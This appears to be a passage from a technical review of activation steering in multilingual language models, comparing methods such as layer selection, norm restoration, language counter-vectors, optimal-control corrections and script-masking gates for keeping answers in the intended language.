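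The best strength also depends on the layer. When Gurgurov and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B towards a language, α = 1 was enough in the early layers, while α = 5 worked best around layer 20. In early layers, α = 5 badly damaged coherence, but in later layers the text stayed coherent at that strength. In contrast, *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* reports that language steering failed at every strength at the latest of four tested layers. That study built its vectors from the last position of the prompt instead of averaging over all tokens, which may explain part of the disagreement. An engineer therefore can't assume that a layer that worked well in one study will work in a different setup.

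*Multilingual Steering by Design* offers a rule for predicting good layers before steering. At each layer, the researchers correlate the vectors of all languages and compute

f = largest eigenvalue / sum of all eigenvalues

The value of f is 1 if all the language vectors point the same way and 1/21 if 21 languages are uncorrelated, so 1 − f measures how distinct the languages are. The rule selects layers where f equals 1 − f, which are layers 14 and 23 in Gemma-2-9B and layers 13 to 15 in Llama-3.1-8B. Steering into a language other than the prompt's worked best near these layers.

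Keeping a Spanish answer in Spanish is a different task, and the rule did not predict the best layers for it. When the researchers reinforced the language that the prompt already called for, Llama's results improved steadily with depth, while Gemma's were better in earlier layers. The rule also does not indicate where a concept vector damages the language least.

### Restoring the activation's size

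Adding a vector usually makes the activation longer. Norm restoration shrinks it back to its original length:

h′ = ‖h‖ · (h + αv) / ‖h + αv‖

*ReCoVeR the Target Language* includes this step as an optional setting, on the hypothesis that it helps prevent the output from collapsing.

Rescaling a steered activation to its original length also shrinks the component that encodes the output language. Suppose an activation has 10 units in the Spanish direction, and steering adds 10 units in a perpendicular direction that represents the sea. The sum is about 14.1 units long, and rescaling it to 10 leaves about 7.1 units in each direction.

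The next layer normalises its input, so it receives the same direction with or without restoration. Restoration makes a difference when that layer adds its own output. If the layer adds 5 units towards Spanish, the Spanish part becomes 1.5 times the sea part without restoration and 1.7 times with it. Restoration therefore lets later layers correct more of the disturbance.

It also changes what happens when steering is very strong, because the vector no longer outgrows what the later layers add. But if the engineer steers every position, every activation at the steered layer still points along v, so information about the prompt's language is lost at that layer.

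### Adding a vector for the wanted language

Instead of cleaning the concept vector, an engineer can add a counter-vector r for the language the answer should be in:

h′ = h + αv + βr

In the two-dimensional example, the sea vector pushes the activation 30 units towards English at α = 10. Adding 30 units towards Spanish at the same layer gives the same activation as projecting out the language direction. A larger β adds a safety margin that projection can't provide, but it also introduces a new disturbance.

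*ReCoVeR the Target Language* builds such vectors from sentences translated into many languages. To get a language's vector at each layer, the researchers subtract the average activation over all languages from that language's average. If the answer should be in the same language as the prompt, they add that language's vector. If it should be in a different language, they add the target language's vector minus the prompt language's. They steer at every layer, on every prompt token except the first.

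The table gives the percentage of lines in the expected language, before and after steering.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in the language of the prompt | 98.7 → 99.1 | 98.3 → 97.7 | 88.4 → 87.8 |
| English prompt, answer in another language | 91.0 → 97.9 | 92.3 → 95.2 | 81.8 → 94.5 |
| Non-English prompt, answer in another language | 33.1 → 93.7 | 58.0 → 88.1 | 35.7 → 76.1 |

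The large gains come from tasks where the model must answer in a different language from the prompt. The top row is closest to the case of a steered Spanish recipe, and there the counter-vector changed little and slightly hurt two of the models. Llama and Qwen had little room to improve, but Gemma did. A version with a small component trained on 4,400 examples raised Gemma to 98.1%. Without an experiment that adds a concept vector, it is hard to say how much of the loss caused by steering either version would recover.

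ReCoVeR mostly preserved the quality of the answers. On a multiple-choice knowledge test in five languages, Llama's accuracy changed by at most 0.4 points. On open questions in the prompt's language, it fell from 64.4% to 61.3%. An earlier method, which changes only the dimensions most useful for identifying a language, reduced it to 52.8%. ReCoVeR suggests that changing so few dimensions may produce activations unlike those the later layers normally receive.

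Switching the output language can also change the factual content of an answer. When a German prompt asked which star is nearest to Earth and requested an answer in French, unsteered Llama answered in German that it was Proxima Centauri. With ReCoVeR, Llama answered in clumsy French that it was the Sun.

### Interference between language and behaviour vectors

*Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* comes closest to testing a counter-vector during concept steering. The researchers gave two Llama and two Qwen models English prompts and steered the answers into nine other languages, while also adding a vector for conciseness, a vector that affects whether the model refuses a request, or both. They applied the language and behaviour vectors at different layers, respectively 6 and 14 in Llama-3.1-8B and 10 and 22 in Qwen2.5-14B.

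Each combination's score was the harmonic mean of language accuracy, relevance and the strength of the behaviour, and the baseline was written instructions asking for the same things. Combining the language vector with the refusal-related vector beat the instructions on average in all four models. Combining the language vector with the conciseness vector generally did worse than the instructions, and the results varied more between languages. Using all three vectors together beat the instructions but varied the most between languages.

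The researchers attribute these differences to the angles between the vectors. The language and refusal-related vectors were almost at right angles, while the language and conciseness vectors overlapped slightly in late layers. In Qwen2.5-32B, adding the refusal-related vector lowered the score only for German and Russian, the two languages whose vectors overlapped most with it in late layers. The researchers describe this as preliminary support for the idea that vectors must be at right angles to combine well.

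Simple addition does not explain why this overlap should hurt. Let two vectors of length 1 have a cosine similarity of c, and add α times the behaviour vector and β times the language vector at the same layer. The total pushes are

towards the language: β + αc

towards the behaviour: α + βc

With an overlap of c = 0.1, steering strengths of α = 60 and β = 40 become effective strengths of 64 and 46. A positive overlap strengthens both effects, and only a negative one would make the vectors cancel. The overlap between the language and conciseness vectors was slight and positive, so any harm it did more likely came from over-steering than from cancellation. The researchers also added the two vectors at different layers, well before the late layers where they measured the overlap, so the measured overlap never applied to a direct sum of the two.

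Two other explanations are worth testing. The behaviour vector may work less well because it acts on activations that the language vector has already changed. The overlap was also larger for languages that need more tokens for the same text, and the researchers note that it may partly reflect length in tokens. To distinguish these effects, one could keep the behaviour vector fixed, vary the language vector's strength, and record language accuracy and behaviour separately.

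The experiment shows that language control and behaviour control can work together. But every prompt was in English and every target was another language, so it doesn't show that a counter-vector keeps a Spanish answer in Spanish when a behaviour vector would otherwise turn it into English. Schut and colleagues' experiment combining topic and language vectors doesn't settle this either.

### Corrections that depend on the activation

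A fixed counter-vector pushes every activation equally far, even one that needs no correction. *Language steering in latent space to mitigate unintended code-switching* scales the correction by the activation's position on a language axis d:

h′ = h + s [(h − μ) · d] d

Here μ is the average activation over all languages. The formula multiplies the position on the axis by 1 + s. At s = −1 the position becomes zero, which is an exact projection. Almost all the best settings were far beyond that, from −2.2 to −5.0. At s = −3.5, an activation 10 units on the Russian side ends up 25 units on the English side, so the method behaves more like a strong push into English than a removal.

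The researchers tested the method on excerpts from talks that begin in English and switch to a second language halfway through. Llama-3.2-1B continued each excerpt for 100 tokens, and the researchers scored how mixed the languages were, with 0 for text in a single language. Steering the last two layers reduced the score from 0.59 to 0.02 for Russian and from 0.62 to 0.23 for Spanish. Tuning the steering strength directly on this score reduced the Spanish score further, to 0.11. Across the language pairs and both kinds of tuning, the reductions ranged from 63% to 99%.

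The score doesn't penalise repetition. In one printed example, the continuation contains no Russian but repeats "first year of the" over and over. The tuned scores of 0.01 for Russian and Hindi are lower than the 0.02 for ordinary English continuations, so some of the apparent success may just be repetitive text.

The token probabilities also remained far from normal. For English and Chinese in the Qwen model, the overlap between the steered model's 50 most likely tokens and the 50 most likely after purely English text rose from 3.7% to only 26.5%. One axis evidently doesn't capture everything that changes with the language.

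This formula is also a problem when the model is behaving correctly. Because 1 + s is negative at these settings, the formula would move an activation already on the English side to the other side. The generation test steered only mixed-language prompts, so it doesn't measure how much damage this does to text that needs no correction. All the experiments also steered towards English, whereas users of concept steering more often need to prevent the output from switching to English.

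Michaelov, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models*, avoid this problem with a method from optimal control, the mathematics of reaching a goal at the lowest cost. At each layer, a linear classifier w estimates the probability that an activation belongs to the target language. The method then finds the shortest push θ that raises this probability to at least 1 − ε. If the activation already meets the condition, θ is zero. Otherwise, leaving out the classifier's constant term,

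θ = [log((1 − ε)/ε) − w · h] · w / ‖w‖²

Suppose w has length 0.5 and w · h = −3, so the classifier gives the target language a probability of about 5%. Raising that probability to 90% takes a push of 10.4 units, and raising it to 99.999999% (ε = 10⁻⁸) takes 42.8. The best single setting in the study was ε = 10⁻⁸, applied at every layer. The push is the shortest that reaches the target probability, but with a target this high it may still be long.

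Michaelov and colleagues try to avoid what they call an unnatural activation, which lies in the right region for the language but has lost other information. Their method moves the activation only along w and leaves everything at a right angle to w unchanged. This limits the loss but doesn't guarantee a natural activation, since real activations with that language coordinate may also differ in other dimensions.

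The team tested eight models on unfinished stories in English, Spanish, Hindi and Chinese. Steering alone had to make the model write the last sentence in another of these languages. An answer counted only if it was in the target language, reasonably fluent, and closer in meaning to a plausible ending than to an implausible one. The method did better than a difference of means in five models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, about the same in Qwen 3, and worse in EuroLLM and Gemma 3. In EuroLLM it worked for English targets and from English to Spanish, but otherwise failed.

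A likely reason is that the classifier separates two languages without identifying what makes the model write them. Gurgurov and colleagues found a similar gap in Llama-3.1-8B, where their classifiers recognised the language with more than 99% accuracy from layer 14 on. Steering along the classifiers' directions scored only 48.6, compared with 84.5 for steering with a difference of means. A two-way classifier also puts every other language on one side of its boundary, so an activation on the "Spanish" side may come from Portuguese text.

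Optimal control is attractive for concept steering because it could be applied after the concept vector and correct only the activations that are about to move away from Spanish. Michaelov and colleagues steered only language, so this use remains a proposal.

### Masking tokens at decoding

The last chance to intervene is when the model picks a token. The Language Confusion Gate of Zhang and colleagues is a small network that reads the model's last activation and predicts which scripts may come next. If a likely candidate belongs to a forbidden script, the gate masks it by setting its probability to zero.

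To train the gate, Zhang and colleagues used the model's own candidates, after correcting for a bias in the unembedding matrix. A token's score is

score = ‖h‖ · ‖e‖ · cos(h, e)

where h is the last activation after normalisation and e is the token's row in the matrix. A long row amplifies the score regardless of meaning. In Qwen3-8B, 10.7% of Chinese and Japanese tokens have rows among the longest 5% in the vocabulary, compared with 4.6% of Latin tokens and 0.14% of tokens in the remaining scripts. Dividing each score by the length of the row often removes the wrong script from the top candidates. This bias may also help explain why a strongly steered Qwen model produces Chinese words.

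In the translation test on unsteered models, the gate reduced the share of Qwen3-8B answers with stray Chinese or Japanese characters from 4.5% to 0.1%. The share with stray Latin letters fell from 12.1% to 2.0%. Translation quality stayed the same.

Masking changes the output token but not the activation behind it. The concept vector is still there at the next step, and the same wrong-language token may again have the highest probability before masking. Masking an early mistake keeps a foreign word from making more words in its language likely, which could prevent some switches. But the answer may lose quality if the model has to use words that steering has made unlikely.

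A mask based on script can make a switch to English more likely. In the invented example of the three words for love, masking the Chinese word at α = 20 raises *amor* from 6% to 12% and *love* from 47% to 88%. The mask can't distinguish Spanish from English because both use Latin letters.

Several of the gate's safeguards would also weaken it under strong steering. The gate doesn't intervene if none of the model's likely candidates belongs to a script it allows. It always allows the script of the previous word, so after a name like Bob Dylan in a Chinese text, it wouldn't block an English continuation. The gate also bases its prediction on the steered activation, so it may classify English as appropriate if steering makes that activation resemble one from an English text.

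These safeguards exist because foreign scripts are often legitimate. A strict ban on Latin letters in a Russian answer would block *Python*, many product names and most program code. Even with the safeguards, the gate blocked about 13% of the English insertions that human annotators had judged natural. In sentences where the reference translation contains Latin letters, the share of Qwen3-8B translations with any Latin letters fell from 46.3% to 25.9%, below the 38.4% in the human references. Qwen3-8B solved 84.4% of programming problems posed in Arabic and Hebrew at least once in ten attempts, down from 86.7%.

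### The price of forcing a language

An answer in the right language is of little use if it no longer addresses the question. Gurgurov and colleagues measured whether Llama-3.1-8B answered in the right language and whether its answers were relevant, comparing a written instruction such as "Respond in German" with a difference-of-means language vector. The judge scored relevance regardless of the answer's language.

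| Target language | In the target language, instruction | In the target language, vector | Relevance, instruction | Relevance, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 27.7% | 99.5% | 93.2% | 81.8% |
| Japanese | 32.4% | 85.9% | 92.4% | 83.4% |
| Russian | 41.3% | 99.2% | 94.3% | 94.8% |
| Swahili | 95.8% | 51.7% | 74.5% | 48.0% |
| Average of 32 languages | 54.8% | 83.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |

For Korean, the vector almost eliminated answers in the wrong language, but relevance fell by 11.4 points. Russian showed no such loss, and for Swahili the vector was worse on both measures. So the trade-off depends on the language, probably in part on how well the model handles it.

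The Korean figures may exaggerate the damage from steering. With the instruction, 72% of the answers weren't in Korean, yet they counted fully towards relevance. Some of the loss may come from Llama writing worse Korean than English. A fair comparison would judge only the Korean answers from both methods.

In Aya-Expanse-8B, a model built for multilingual use, the instruction worked better than the vector. It put 94.7% of the answers into the target language, compared with 80.7% for the vector, and had a higher combined score (90.2 against 83.1). So it makes sense to try an instruction such as "Answer in Spanish" before adding a counter-vector. But an instruction works only through the prompt, which has less influence as steering gets stronger. An engineer can strengthen a counter-vector along with the concept vector, but then has to check that the answer is still on topic.
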